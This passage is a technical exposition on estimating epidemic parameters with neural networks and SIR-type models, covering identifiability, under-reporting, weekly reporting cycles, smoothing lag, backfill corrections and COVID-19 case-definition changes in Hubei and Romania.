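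### Model-generated data in Lombardy

Simulated data can also train a network that forecasts counts. Dimarco, Ferrarese and Pareschi (2025), in *Augmented data and neural networks for robust epidemic forecasting*, fitted an epidemic model with asymptomatic cases to Lombardy's second COVID-19 wave and used it to generate extra training data. The training period, 21 October 2020 to 8 January 2021, has 80 daily values. The model generated five values a day for each of five settings of the uncertain recovery rates, or 2,000 in all.

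Two kinds of network were trained on the real series and on the model-generated one. The autoregressive network predicts the number infected from the previous five values and feeds its forecasts back in as inputs. The other is a physics-informed neural network (PINN). The table gives each network's largest error over the ten test days, 9 to 18 January.

| Largest error per 10,000 people | Autoregressive, real data | Autoregressive, generated data | PINN, real data | PINN, generated data |
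|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without age groups | 12 | 2.1 | 12 | 10 |
| Under 18 | 19 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 19–24 | 17 | 2 | 17 | 3 |
| 25–49 | 16 | 1 | 14 | 3 |
| 50–64 | 15 | 1 | 14 | 4 |
| 65–74 | 17 | 2 | 14 | 10 |
| Over 75 | 15 | 17 | 27 | 14 |

The generated data cut the autoregressive network's error by a factor of 8 to 16 in five of the six age groups, but slightly increased it in the over-75s, the group at greatest risk. The PINN improved in every group, but usually by less, since its loss already contains the model's equations.

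Some of the gain may come from information in the test period. Dimarco and colleagues trained the networks only on data up to 8 January, but they calibrated the model for each day on a window from three days before to four days after. The generated values for 8 January therefore reflect real counts up to 12 January, four days into the test. The networks trained on real data received no information from the test period.

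For a longer forecast, they trained on 30 days of generated data and predicted the next 45. The PINN reproduced the epidemic's peak, but the autoregressive network did not. They ran this test only with generated data, so it can't show whether the augmentation helped.

### Delays that the simulator leaves out

Ward, Cannon and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism*, measured how neural posterior estimation (NPE) performs when real counts contain something the simulator doesn't. They trained an NPE network on 50,000 simulated SIR epidemics to estimate β and γ from six summaries of the infection curve: its mean, median and maximum, the day of the peak, the day by which half the infections had occurred, and the autocorrelation (how closely each day's count follows the previous day's).

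Ward and colleagues then altered 1,000 test epidemics by moving 5% of each weekend day's infections to the following Monday. With 1,000 infections a day, the reports for Saturday, Sunday and Monday would be 950, 950 and 1,100. This hardly affects the first five summaries, but it lowers the autocorrelation below what the simulator can reproduce, as *Misspecification-robust Sequential Neural Likelihood for Simulation-based Inference* (2023) also notes. The network then has to extrapolate, which often makes its answers overconfident or misleading, according to *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026). In Ward and colleagues' tests, which also covered other kinds of simulator, plain NPE occasionally gave the true parameters almost no probability.

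Two remedies did better than plain NPE. One adds random errors to the simulated summaries before training. The other leaves the trained network unchanged and corrects the real summaries before they go into it, moving them towards values that the simulator could have produced. Both assume that each summary is equally likely to be accurate or wrong by an unknown, possibly large amount, and neither contains any information about weekends. Correcting the summaries did slightly better than adding errors. It also identified the autocorrelation as the faulty summary, which would lead a modeller to look at the day-to-day pattern.

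A 5% shift is mild compared with the weekly pattern in Romania, where the average Monday count was 45% below the average Tuesday count. Petrica and Popescu did not simulate this pattern. They removed it from the real data with two-week averages, which makes their estimated rates lag the epidemic by about a week.

Modellers can include reporting delays in the simulation. *Sensitivity-Aware Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2023) adds a reporting delay and random noise to an SIR simulator of COVID-19 and trains the network to estimate both along with the epidemic rates. In the baseline setting, 95% of the simulated delays are between about 5 and 12 days, so training gives the network little basis for recognising a three-week delay. The exact shape of the delay distribution may matter less. *Reporting delays* (2023), which uses a statistical method without a neural network, recovered artificial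 delays in 50 simulated SIRD epidemics to within about two days, with similar results when the assumed delay distribution was wrong.

Newer methods apply the correction after training, so one network can be used on many datasets. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (Khoo, Prangle and colleagues, 2026) replaces the summary of the real data with the one whose simulated data lie closest to the observations. The method uses a distance measure that a few extreme values can't dominate, and it applies the correction only when a check finds a mismatch.

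Such checks can't detect an error that leaves the data looking normal. If an agency misses half of all infections every day, the early curve is identical to that of an outbreak half the size, and its summary statistics look normal. DeepIMC doesn't estimate the fraction of infections reported, so in Utah it treated confirmed cases as the total number of infections.

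## Why one epidemic curve fits many parameter values

The transmission rate β and the recovery rate γ can be as hard to estimate from a case curve as the share of infections that go unreported. Very different pairs of β and γ can produce the same curve, so training a network on that curve cannot show which pair is correct.

### What early growth determines

Near the start of an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the SIR equation for the infectious group becomes:

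dI/dt = βI − γI = (β − γ)I

Here γ covers everyone who leaves the infectious group, including people who die. The solution is the exponential growth formula from the ten-week forecasts, I(t) = I(0) × e^((β − γ)t), which depends only on the difference between the two rates. The infectious group grows by 22% a day with β = 0.30 and γ = 0.10, and at the same rate with β = 0.25 and γ = 0.05. But R0 is β/γ, which is 3 for the first pair and 5 for the second.

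Different values of β can also produce the same count of new infections. The daily count is βI, so 10,000 infectious people at β = 0.30 cause 3,000 new infections a day, and so do 12,000 at β = 0.25. A modeller rarely knows I(0) well enough to tell these cases apart.

Forecasts for the next week would be almost identical, but forecasts of the peak would differ. If the rates stay constant, the SIR equations predict that 30% of the population is infectious at the peak when R0 is 3, and 48% when R0 is 5.

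### The reporting fraction

Suppose an agency reports a constant fraction ρ of infections. The reported infectious group is then Ĩ = ρI, and multiplying the SIR equation by ρ gives:

dĨ/dt = (βS/N − γ)Ĩ

The reporting fraction has cancelled. It survives only inside S, which depends on all infections to date, reported or not:

S/N = 1 − (reported infections to date)/(ρN)

In a city of 1,000,000 with 1,000 reported infections, the susceptible share S/N is 0.998 if the reporting rate ρ is 0.5 and 0.99 if ρ is 0.1. With β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, the growth rates are 0.199 and 0.197 per day, too close to distinguish in real counts. After 50,000 reported infections, the growth rates would be 0.17 and 0.05, but by then a lockdown that lowers β could have caused the same slowdown.

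Prior immunity makes the problem worse. Bergström, Favero and Britton (2026), in *Identifiability in Epidemic Models with Prior Immunity and Under-Reporting*, add a share π of the population that is immune from the start. If C is the number of reported infections to date, then:

βS/N = β(1 − π) − (β/ρ) × C/N

The epidemic curve depends on β, ρ and π only through β(1 − π) and β/ρ. Even a perfect record of the whole epidemic therefore gives only two numbers from which to estimate three unknowns. Bergström and colleagues prove that any two sets of values with the same β(1 − π) and β/ρ produce identical curves.

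Their example is an influenza-like outbreak with R0 = 1.9, ρ = 0.4 and 30% of people immune. A modeller who wrongly assumes that nobody was immune would get exactly the same curve from R0 = 1.33 and ρ = 0.28. (The paper prints 1.14 and 0.24 for this case. That pair preserves β/ρ but not β(1 − π), so it is probably a slip.)

A survey can supply the missing number. Bergström and colleagues simulated 100 outbreaks among 10,000 people. When they tested 1,000 people for immunity at the start, their estimates of R0 averaged 1.88 with a standard deviation of 0.09. When they instead surveyed at the peak to find what share of infections had been reported, the average was 1.82. The standard deviation rose to 0.29 because far fewer people are infectious at the peak than were immune at the start. Both methods assume γ is known and use the complete epidemic.

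### A new transmission rate every day

If β can change daily, each new observation adds a new unknown. Suppose an infectious group grows from 1,000 to 1,200 and then to 1,380 while nearly everyone is susceptible. It grows by 20% on the first day and 15% on the second, and β on each day is that day's growth rate plus γ.

| Assumed γ | β, day 1 | β, day 2 | Re, day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 4.0 |
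| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 1.75 |

All three rows reproduce the counts exactly, and so would any other value of γ. The only conclusion they share is that Re is above 1, which we can see from the counts without a model.

Reported recoveries and deaths would determine γ and μ in this example, but a good fit would still not test the model. If the rates can change each day, as in one version of the model by Long and colleagues, some set of rates will fit almost any counts. A network restricts β somewhat because its output is usually a smooth curve. The estimate then depends on β changing smoothly, which is a poor assumption when a government closes schools, because transmission can change abruptly.

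### Exact data and noisy data

A model is structurally identifiable if, with exact data, two different sets of parameters can never produce the same observed curve. Bergström's three parameters cannot be identified in this sense, and more counts of the same kind would not help. Su and colleagues had a similar problem when they could not separate transmission from waning immunity using infection counts alone.

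Practical identifiability depends on the data a modeller has. Under a definition in *Practical identifiability and parameter estimation of compartmental epidemiological models* (2024), a parameter is practically identifiable if its estimate has a finite confidence interval. If a parameter is structurally but not practically identifiable, smaller measurement errors or more data points can make it practically identifiable.

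β and γ in the plain SIR model are structurally identifiable. *Parameter Estimation from ICC curves* (2020) notes that exact cumulative cases and the size of the susceptible population determine all the model's parameters, because the curve bends as S falls. The question is whether anyone can measure the bend.

Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, simulated 1,000 noisy versions of one epidemic in a city of ten million, with β = 0.21 and γ = 0.07, up to about the peak on day 120. The true R0 was 3, but the estimates ranged from 1.88 to 5.01. The estimates of β and γ lay along a line on which β − γ barely changed. The noise had a standard deviation of about 31,600 cases a day, which is roughly 15% of daily infections at the peak but more than the infections on any of the first 80 days. Still, the data covered the time in which more than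 half of the city became infected.

They then fitted the model to New York City's reported cases from 29 February to 14 March 2020, assuming a different reporting fraction each time.

| Assumed ρ | β | γ | β − γ | R0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.69 | 19.03 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| 0.05 | 4.82 | 4.22 | 0.60 | 1.14 |
| 0.10 | 2.20 | 1.58 | 0.62 | 1.39 |
| 0.20 | 1.07 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 2.35 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 3.58 |

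β − γ hardly moves, while R0 more than triples. The first row is impossible, since it implies that people were infectious for about 76 minutes. The growth rate is also suspiciously high. At 0.6 per day, cases nearly double daily, and Melikechi and colleagues point out that testing was expanding at the time.

Although ρ cancels from the growth equation, it still matters here because the level of the reported curve depends on ρβI(0). The product ρβ is between 0.20 and 0.24 in every row, as we would expect if the fit held I(0) fixed, so that a lower ρ forced β up. If I(0) were free, early data would constrain β even less.

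Conclusions about practical identifiability also depend on the noise a modeller assumes. According to *Parameter Estimation from ICC curves*, two studies of the SEIR model disagreed about whether cumulative data identify its parameters. One multiplied the cumulative counts by random factors, and the other added random noise to the daily counts. The second method is more realistic, because errors in a cumulative count build up from day to day and so are not independent.

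Larger models don't avoid the problem. *On Parameter Identifiability in Network-Based Epidemic Models* describes a comparison by Roosa and Chowell in which R0 remained identifiable as the models grew, but its uncertainty increased with the number of parameters.

### Five death counts

Petrica and Popescu based their neural networks on a theorem about the SIRD model with under-reporting. Under this theorem, the exact cumulative death counts for days 0 to 4, together with the reported numbers of infectious and recovered people on day 0, uniquely determine β, γ, μ and ρ.

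The proof reduces the model to a single equation. If x is the share of the population that has died since day 0, and all groups are shares of the population, then:

dx/dt = a − bx + c(1 − e^(−kx))

a = μĨ(0)/ρ, b = γ + μ, c = μS(0), k = β/μ

Two such curves that pass through the same five points must have the same rate of change at four or more values of x. The two rates, as functions of x, must then have equal slopes at three values and equal curvatures at two, which is possible only if c and k are the same in both. Then b and a are also the same, and the four constants determine the four parameters.

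The theorem establishes structural identifiability. To see how much precision it requires, we can expand the exponential for small x:

dx/dt ≈ a + (βS(0) − γ − μ)x − (β²S(0)/2μ)x² + …

The first two terms contain only the initial death rate and the growth rate. The individual parameters can be told apart only through the terms in x², x³ and higher powers, and x is tiny after four days.

Two epidemics in a country of ten million both start with 5,000 reported infectious and 5,000 reported recovered people. Solving the SIRD equations gives the deaths in each.

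| | Epidemic A | Epidemic B |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| γ | 0.098 | 0.049 |
| μ | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| ρ | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| R0 | 3 | 5 |
| Truly infectious on day 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Deaths since day 0, by day 1 | 22.1 | 22.1 |
| by day 2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| by day 3 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| by day 4 | 122.3 | 122.2 |

The two series of deaths differ in their exact fractional values, as the theorem requires. But deaths are counted in whole numbers, and the two series are identical once rounded. About 40 people die on the fourth day, and chance alone would typically shift that number by about six, roughly fifty times the difference between the two epidemics.

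The networks received more data than the theorem requires, including the reported numbers of infectious and recovered people on three days. Those numbers would distinguish A from B, since A would have about 540 reported recoveries on the first day and B about 270. But Romania's recovery data were weak, with almost three weeks of zeros and a jump of 44,000 in one day after a change of definition. Even good recovery counts would not separate μ from ρ, because half the death rate among twice as many infections gives the same number of deaths. This may partly explain why the estimates of ρ ranged from about 0.1 to 0.9.

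### Taking the recovery rate from clinical data

The simplest remedy is to take γ from studies of how long patients are infectious. Since β − γ is easy to estimate, β follows at once, and R0 becomes:

R0 = 1 + (growth rate) × (average infectious period)

Melikechi and colleagues recommend this approach because γ depends on the pathogen and not on social behaviour, and so tends to be more stable than β. However, the estimate of R0 then depends largely on the clinical figure. At a growth rate of 0.2 per day, an infectious period of 5 days gives an R0 of 2, 10 days gives 3, and the 14 days that Bousquet and colleagues assumed gives 3.8. Behaviour also affects γ to some extent, because people who isolate after a positive test stop infecting others before they recover.

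The formula also assumes that people are infectious as soon as they are infected. An SEIR model adds an exposed stage before the infectious one, so R0 is the product of two similar factors, one for each stage. If the exposed stage lasts five days and the infectious stage ten, R0 = (1 + 0.2 × 5) × (1 + 0.2 × 10) = 6, twice the SIR value for the same growth rate. This is consistent with the test by Gostic and colleagues, in which the SIR-based method gave values that were too low while the epidemic was growing quickly.

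### Choosing a model that deaths can identify

In *A Modified PINN Approach for Identifiable Compartmental Models in Epidemiology*, Hu, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) checked their model for structural identifiability before training a physics-informed neural network (PINN). They used software to test which parameters the curves of confirmed cases and deaths determine. The model separates confirmed cases, who are in quarantine, from unconfirmed infectious people, a share ρ of whom are later diagnosed.

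Confirmed cases alone did not determine R0, ρ or the fatality rate. Adding deaths did not help determine R0 or ρ if everyone who died had first been diagnosed, because those deaths depend only on the confirmed group, which is already in the data. If undiagnosed people also die, at the same rate as diagnosed people, the case and death curves together determine all the rates. If the two fatality rates differ, the modeller has to know the fatality rate for undiagnosed people.

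Hu and colleagues chose the version with one shared fatality rate, f, and rearranged its equations so that each one introduced as few new unknowns as possible. In the first, C is the number of currently confirmed cases and T is the average time from diagnosis to recovery or death:

(1 − ρ) dC/dt − (ρ/f) dD/dt + C/T = 0

With f and T supplied, the only unknown is ρ. The next equation gives the number of unconfirmed infectious people, another gives S, and the last gives R0. The network minimises the residuals of all these equations at once, but the arrangement keeps the unknowns from interfering with each other. With the standard PINN loss, training was slow and the estimates were often wrong.

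In the test, the network received 40 days of simulated data without noise, along with the values f = 0.05, T = 9.2 days and an infectious period of 8.3 days. It recovered R0 = 2 and ρ = 0.8 almost exactly. On 90 days of data from Alabama, it fitted cases and deaths closely, but nobody knows the true ρ there.

The estimate of ρ depends strongly on the supplied fatality rate, f. Suppose 800 people are diagnosed and 35 die in a day, while the confirmed group grows by 300. The equation gives ρ = 0.8 with f = 0.05, but 0.68 with f = 0.04 and 0.91 with f = 0.06. Assuming a shared rate is also doubtful, since severely ill people are more likely to get tested. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that two rates would be more realistic.

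### Rebuilding the unobserved groups

In *Estimate Epidemiological Parameters Given Partial Observations Based on Algebraically Observable PINNs*, Komatsu (2024) used algebra to fill in the groups that nobody counts. If σ is the rate at which exposed people become infectious, and all groups are shares of the population, the SEIR equations give:

E = (I′ + γI)/σ

S = (I″ + (σ + γ)I′ + σγI)/(βσI)

I′ and I″ are the first and second derivatives of the infectious curve. For any guess at σ, these formulas turn data on I into data on S, E and R, and a PINN then trains on all four. An outer search tries 30 values of σ and keeps the one with the lowest test error.

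The true σ was 0.2, and the method returned 0.198. An ordinary PINN trained on I alone returned 0.303 or 0.252, depending on when training stopped. Komatsu supplied β, γ and the initial values, so the exact curve of I was enough to determine σ. The ordinary PINN's error therefore came from training.

The derivatives were exact too, because they came from the simulated epidemic, including its hidden exposed group. Real data would require estimating them from counts, which magnifies noise. Suppose 10,000 people are infectious, the number grows by 5% a day, and each count has a random error of 1%. With the values of β, γ and σ in this test (0.26, 0.1 and 0.2), the true S is about 72% of the population. The second derivative is about 25, but calculating it from three successive counts gives an error of about 245. That error alone would typically shift the estimate of S by 47 percentage points.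 Smoothing would reduce the error but would also blur real changes.

A follow-up by Komatsu (2025), *Algebraically Observable Physics-Informed Neural Network and its Application to Epidemiological Modelling*, added noise to the data. The error in σ was 83% lower than with the ordinary PINN when the noise was up to 5% of the population, and 88% lower when it was up to 10%. The derivatives still came from the model's equations with the true parameters, so the experiment did not test estimating them from noisy data, the step most sensitive to noise.

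### Choosing a network by its confidence intervals

A network that supplies β(t) inside the SIR equations has the same difficulty as a daily β if it has too many weights. Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto (2026), in *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling*, treat the weights as model parameters and calculate a confidence interval for each. Their method, iNODE, works as follows:

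1. List small networks with at least four observations for every adjustable value.
2. Write each network out as a formula inside the differential equations, and fit it with a global search.
3. Calculate how strongly each weight affects the predicted data, and from that a confidence interval for each one.
4. Rank the networks by fit, number of parameters, and the largest and median confidence intervals, and choose the best overall.

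iNODE was tested on simulated SIR epidemics in which only the infectious group was observed. The chosen network had two hidden units, and the whole model had eight adjustable values, including the recovery rate γ. A conventional neural ODE, chosen by its fit, had 34. Both fitted the infectious curve well, with errors below 0.5% for iNODE and at most 1.1% for the conventional model. But the error in the transmission rate β(t) was 0.16% for iNODE and 20.35% for the conventional model.

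Besides the size of the network, the way iNODE searches for the weights probably helped it recover β(t). The conventional search also included a network with two hidden units, but that network did not recover β(t) as well.

The data mattered even more. The table shows the widest confidence interval for the same eight-parameter model, as a percentage of the estimate.

| Data on the infectious group | Widest interval |
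|---|---|
| One epidemic, 60 measurements | 1,757% |
| One epidemic over a longer period, 80 measurements | 474% |
| Two epidemics, 40 measurements each | 17% |

The two epidemics had the same β(t) and γ but started with different numbers of susceptible and infectious people, so comparing them separates β from γ. If 90% of people are susceptible in one epidemic and 60% in the other on the same day, the difference between their growth rates equals 0.3β. If the infectious groups grow at 0.17 and 0.08 per day, that difference is 0.09, so β is 0.30 and γ is 0.10.

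For real outbreaks, a modeller would need two places where transmission rose and fell identically, and would need to know how many people were susceptible in each. The simulation provided both and had no under-reporting.

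## Noisy counts and changes in reporting

Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto simulated epidemics with complete counts. Real counts have random and systematic errors, and the systematic ones distort estimates more. When Shaier and colleagues added 20% random noise to simulated data, their estimate of β was still within 1% of the true value, because random errors partly cancel. A change in how an agency counts shifts every later figure in the same direction, and fitting a model with no term for the change makes the shift look like part of the epidemic.

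The reporting fraction ρ cancels out of the growth equation only while it is constant. If I people are infectious and the agency reports a fraction ρ of them, then:

growth rate of ρI = growth rate of I + growth rate of ρ

In an SIR model, Re = 1 + r/γ, where r is the growth rate of I. A model that uses the reported growth rate as r therefore adds the growth rate of ρ, divided by γ, to its estimate of Re.

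Suppose infections are constant, so that Re is 1, and new test sites raise ρ from 20% to 30% within a week. Reported cases grow by half, a rate of ln(1.5)/7 = 0.058 per day. With γ = 0.1, the estimated Re is 1.58. A forecast that extends this growth for another four weeks predicts five times as many cases as the agency will report if ρ stays at 30%.

The error also depends on how a model uses the counts. A method based on the growth of daily new cases gives 1.58 from the first day. A SIRD model divides new infections by the size of the infectious group, which still includes people recorded when ρ was 20%. If the agency records the recovery of everyone whose infection it recorded, the SIRD estimate climbs to 1.33 by the end of the week. A week after ρ stops rising, the estimate is still 1.14.

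### Test capacity and home tests

China's reporting fraction changed far more than this in January 2020. *Transmission dynamics and control measures of COVID-19 outbreak in China* estimates that the authorities detected and reported 3.5% of cases in mainland China before 19 January and 36.6% afterwards. Read, Bridgen and colleagues (2021), in *Novel coronavirus 2019-nCoV (COVID-19)*, put the fraction in Wuhan at 5.0%, which implies about 21,000 infections there between 1 and 22 January.

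A tenfold rise in ρ over two weeks adds 0.17 per day to the growth rate of reported cases and, with γ = 0.1, adds 1.7 to the estimated Re. Both estimates of ρ come from fitted transmission models, so they are subject to the trade-offs between ρ and other parameters described in the last section. But even the nearest ends of the two confidence intervals for mainland China, 8.3% and 26.1%, differ by a factor of three.

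During the Omicron waves, the fraction of infections reported, ρ, fell because many people tested themselves at home and health agencies never received most of the results. Suppose ρ halves over 30 days, a growth rate of −0.023 per day. While infections are growing at 0.1 per day, a model that treats ρ as constant estimates Re as 1.77 when the true value is 2. Around the peak, reported cases level off while infections are still growing by 2.3% a day. The model then estimates Re as 1, implying that infections have stopped growing, when the true value is 1.23.

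Unreported infections also distort the next forecast. If a modeller subtracts only reported infections from the population to get S, the model starts with too many susceptible people.

Bousquet and colleagues gave their LSTM the share of tests that come back positive as an input, which partly corrects for changes in testing. When an agency tests more people and infections are flat, that share usually falls, which distinguishes more testing from more infections. Home tests make the share less reliable because people who go on to a laboratory test have often already tested positive at home.

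### The weekly cycle

Laboratories and health offices report less at weekends. Petrica and Popescu averaged Romania's reported infections by day of the week over 102 weeks. The last column below shows the Re that a SIRD model would estimate for each day if the epidemic were flat, with the infectious group and the number of removals constant.

| Day | Average reported infections | Estimated Re (true value 1) |
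|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2,461 | 0.63 |
| Tuesday | 4,479 | 1.16 |
| Wednesday | 4,525 | 1.17 |
| Thursday | 4,453 | 1.15 |
| Friday | 4,269 | 1.10 |
| Saturday | 4,041 | 1.04 |
| Sunday | 2,909 | 0.75 |

Estimates of Re from the growth of daily counts are much worse. The count rises by 82% between Monday and Tuesday, a growth rate of 0.60 per day, which gives an Re of 7 with γ = 0.1. Between Saturday and Sunday, the estimate is −2.3, which is impossible.

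Using a whole week of data doesn't solve this by itself. If a modeller fits a straight line to the logarithms of seven consecutive counts from a flat epidemic, the result depends on the day the window starts. A window that starts on a Sunday has the low counts at the beginning and gives a growth rate of 0.074 per day and an Re of 1.74. A window that starts on a Tuesday has the low counts at the end and gives −0.099 per day and an Re of 0.01.

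A network can learn a stable weekly pattern if its input is long enough. The LSTM that Yang and colleagues trained had only three days of input, so it could hardly distinguish the usual Sunday drop in reported cases from a real decline. Even a network with two weeks of input will misjudge the drop on a Wednesday public holiday.

### What smoothing costs

Researchers usually smooth noisy counts with a moving average, such as the seven-day mean that Deng used. Petrica and Popescu averaged over fourteen days because Romanian law let health centres report a case up to two weeks late. Both windows include each day of the week equally often, so averaging removes a stable weekly cycle.

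A trailing mean, which uses only past days, lags behind the epidemic. If counts grow at a rate r, the mean of the last n days is this share of today's count:

(1 − e^(−rn)) / [n × (1 − e^(−r))]

At a growth rate of 0.1 per day, the seven-day mean is 76% of today's count and the fourteen-day mean is 57%. As long as growth is steady, these percentages stay constant, so the estimated growth rate and Re are still correct even though the averaged counts are too low.

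A trailing mean of daily counts lags when the trend reverses. For example, if counts grow at 0.1 per day and then fall at 0.05 per day, Re drops from 2 to 0.5 when γ = 0.1. The fourteen-day mean keeps rising until nine days after the peak, when the daily count is already 36% below it. The seven-day mean rises until day four. A model trained on the fourteen-day mean returns an Re above 1 for more than a week after the epidemic has started to shrink.

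A centred average has no such lag because it uses as many days after each date as before it, but this means today's figure depends on counts from later days. If a modeller applies a centred average to the whole series before splitting it, information from the test period leaks into the training set, as it does with the overlapping windows in some LSTM studies.

### Backfill

Agencies publish recent counts before all the reports have arrived and revise them later, a process modellers call backfill. Suppose the latest week's count is 80% complete and the count for the week before is 95% complete. A flat epidemic then seems to shrink at a rate of ln(0.80/0.95)/7 = −0.025 per day, and with γ = 0.1 the estimate of Re is 0.75. With the same reporting gaps, an epidemic growing by 2% a day has a true Re of 1.2 but an estimated Re of 0.95. Later revisions remove the false decline from the old weeks,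 but there is always a false decline in the newest weeks.

A neural network trained on revised counts learns how complete counts change over time, but a forecaster using it in real time has to give it incomplete ones. A retrospective test on data downloaded a year later doesn't reveal the problem, because every value in the download is final.

To measure backfill, a researcher needs the old versions of the data. Kamarthi, Rodríguez and Prakash (2021), in *Back2Future*, saved them every week from April 2020 for 21 signals in the 50 US states. The signals include deaths, hospital admissions, test results, movement data from phones and answers to a symptom survey. They defined the backfill error r weeks after the first publication as:

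|value after r weeks − final value| / |final value|

In their example, a count starts at 223, is 236 for the next two weeks, then jumps to its final value of 404. The third figure is 168 too low, an error of 42% (168/404). They call a value stable once its error stays below 5%.

Across more than 30,000 such sequences, the first published values of the median signal had an average error of 32%. The five worst signals averaged 1,743% and the five best 1.6%. Phone-based and other digital signals also had large errors, averaging 108%. Signals took about four weeks on average to stabilize. Deaths took about three weeks, though the first figures were off by only about 5%. Times also varied widely between states, from 1.55 weeks in Georgia to 3.83 in Texas.

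### A network that corrects for revisions

If revisions follow a pattern, a network can learn it. Kamarthi and colleagues built Back2Future to correct the forecasts of any existing model:

1. Compare the revision histories of all 1,050 signals (21 signals in 50 states) and link those with the most similar histories.
2. Train a recurrent network to predict each signal's next revision from its own history and from those of the linked signals.
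3. Train a second recurrent network on the forecasting model's past forecasts, together with the first published and the revised death counts for the same weeks.
4. Combine the two networks' outputs into one number between −1 and 1, and change the new forecast by that proportion. An output of 0.1 raises it by 10%.

Kamarthi and colleagues retrained everything each week on the data available at the time. The test covered January to June 2021 and five sets of forecasts from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of US deaths from many research groups. One set came from the hub's ensemble, which combines the contributing models. The table shows how much each correction reduced the mean absolute error against revised deaths, averaged over the states. A minus sign means the correction made the forecasts worse. They also tried four simpler correction networks, and the last two columns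 give the best of these in each case.

| Corrected forecast | Back2Future, 2 weeks ahead | Back2Future, 4 weeks ahead | Best simpler network, 2 weeks ahead | Best simpler network, 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 5.3% | 4.4% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| GT-DC (statistical) | 10.3% | 9.9% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| CMU-TS (statistical) | 7.5% | 5.7% | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| YYG (epidemic equations) | 8.9% | 7.3% | −1.3% | −0.8% |
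| UMass-MB (epidemic equations) | 5.4% | 3.3% | 1.6% | 0.4% |

Back2Future was the only method that improved the forecasts of all five models. The two simpler networks, which had no revision data, made the forecasts worse in nearly every case, so the revision histories contain useful information. Networks that used the histories but ignored a model's past forecasts improved its forecasts only slightly.

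The link between backfill and forecast error is less direct than the worked example suggests. Kamarthi and colleagues found that larger revisions went with larger errors for some models and smaller errors for others, including the YYG model. They attribute this to COVID-19 revisions being more complex than those for seasonal flu.

Back2Future needed about six weeks of revision history to reach its full effect. In the first week of June 2020, when national deaths were revised by 48%, it brought the ensemble's forecasts up to 74% closer to the final figures. But Kamarthi and colleagues had tuned the network's settings on June to August 2020, so that week is weak evidence of how it handles unexpected revisions. A network that learns from past revisions has no relevant examples when an agency changes its reporting rules for the first time.

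### Hubei's new case definition

On 12 February 2020, Hubei province began counting suspected patients as cases if a scan showed pneumonia, without waiting for a laboratory test. According to China Services Info's *Feb 13 daily briefing on novel coronavirus cases in China*, the province did this so that these patients could get the same treatment as confirmed cases sooner.

The World Health Organization's (WHO) daily *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) for 12 February gives 2,022 new cases for the whole of China. A day later, WHO reported 14,840 from Hubei alone, of which 13,332 were clinical diagnoses. It left the clinical diagnoses out of its own total for consistency and listed 1,820 new cases for China. Including them gives 15,152. A model that estimates β by dividing new infections by the number infectious gets a value more than eight times as high from 15,152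 as from 1,820.

Transmission was already falling when the outbreak reached its highest daily count. *The comparison of epidemiological characteristics between confirmed and clinically diagnosed cases* calculates the reproduction number (Re) separately for Wuhan's 29,886 confirmed and 21,960 clinically diagnosed patients. In that study, Re fell below 1 on 6 February for confirmed patients and on 8 February for clinically diagnosed patients, at least four days before the highest count.

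The new rule kept the counts higher after the one-day spike. On 14 February, WHO listed 1,728 new laboratory-confirmed cases and 3,095 clinical ones in Hubei, so the wider definition still gave 2.8 times as many cases as the narrow one. *Basic reproduction number and predicted trends of coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic* reports that the authorities returned to the original criteria on 19 February. A model trained on the published series would get a false surge followed by a false collapse a week later.

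China changed its case definition several times that winter. *Scientific research*, a page from the University of Hong Kong's School of Public Health, summarises a study of seven successive versions, which began narrow and became broader. The researchers estimated that China would have counted more than 230,000 cases if the fifth version had applied from the start and there had been enough tests. A review of the study in Johns Hopkins University's Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium notes that ignoring these changes can bias estimates of transmission.

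### Repairing a spike

Keeping the old case definition, as WHO did, gives a consistent series. This works only if the agency publishes the two kinds of case separately, and it leaves out thousands of people who were probably infected.

A moving average doesn't help here, because it spreads the spike without removing it. A seven-day mean turns Hubei's 13,332 clinical cases into about 1,900 extra cases a day for a week, more than the 1,820 laboratory-confirmed cases that all of China reported on the day of the change.

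Another option is to move the extra cases back to earlier dates. *The Impact of Lockdown, Patient Classification, and the Large-Scale Case Screening* does this for Hubei with an exponential curve that runs from 10 January to 12 February. The curve grows from one case to more than 10,000, so about half of the cases fall in the last two or three days, when Re was already below 1. The paper's model fitted the revised series much worse than the original, with a chi-square (a measure of misfit) of 90,900 against 2,440. The paper concludes that the model suits the reported data better than smoothed data, but it is doubtful that this is a strength, because the reported data contain an artificial spike.

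Any redistribution of the spike also uses information that was not available at the time. On 5 February nobody knew how many patients would be counted as cases under a rule introduced a week later. If a modeller spreads the spike over January and early February, trains a network on data up to 5 February and tests it on the following week, the training data already contain information from the test week. The test is then a poor measure of how the method would have performed in real time.

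Modellers can instead give ρ a separate value before and after the date of the change. This adds an unknown that cannot be determined from the first day's data. If daily cases double overnight, either ρ or β may have doubled. Cases stay at the new level if ρ doubled, but if β doubled from 0.1 to 0.2, with γ = 0.1, they keep growing by about 10% a day and double again within a week. Modellers therefore need several more days of counts to tell the two apart, even if they know the exact date of the new rule.

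### Romania's recoveries

In 2020, Romania adopted a new definition of recovery, which added 44,000 recovered patients in one day and roughly doubled the total. Petrica and Popescu date the change to October, but the jump appears in the official totals in September.

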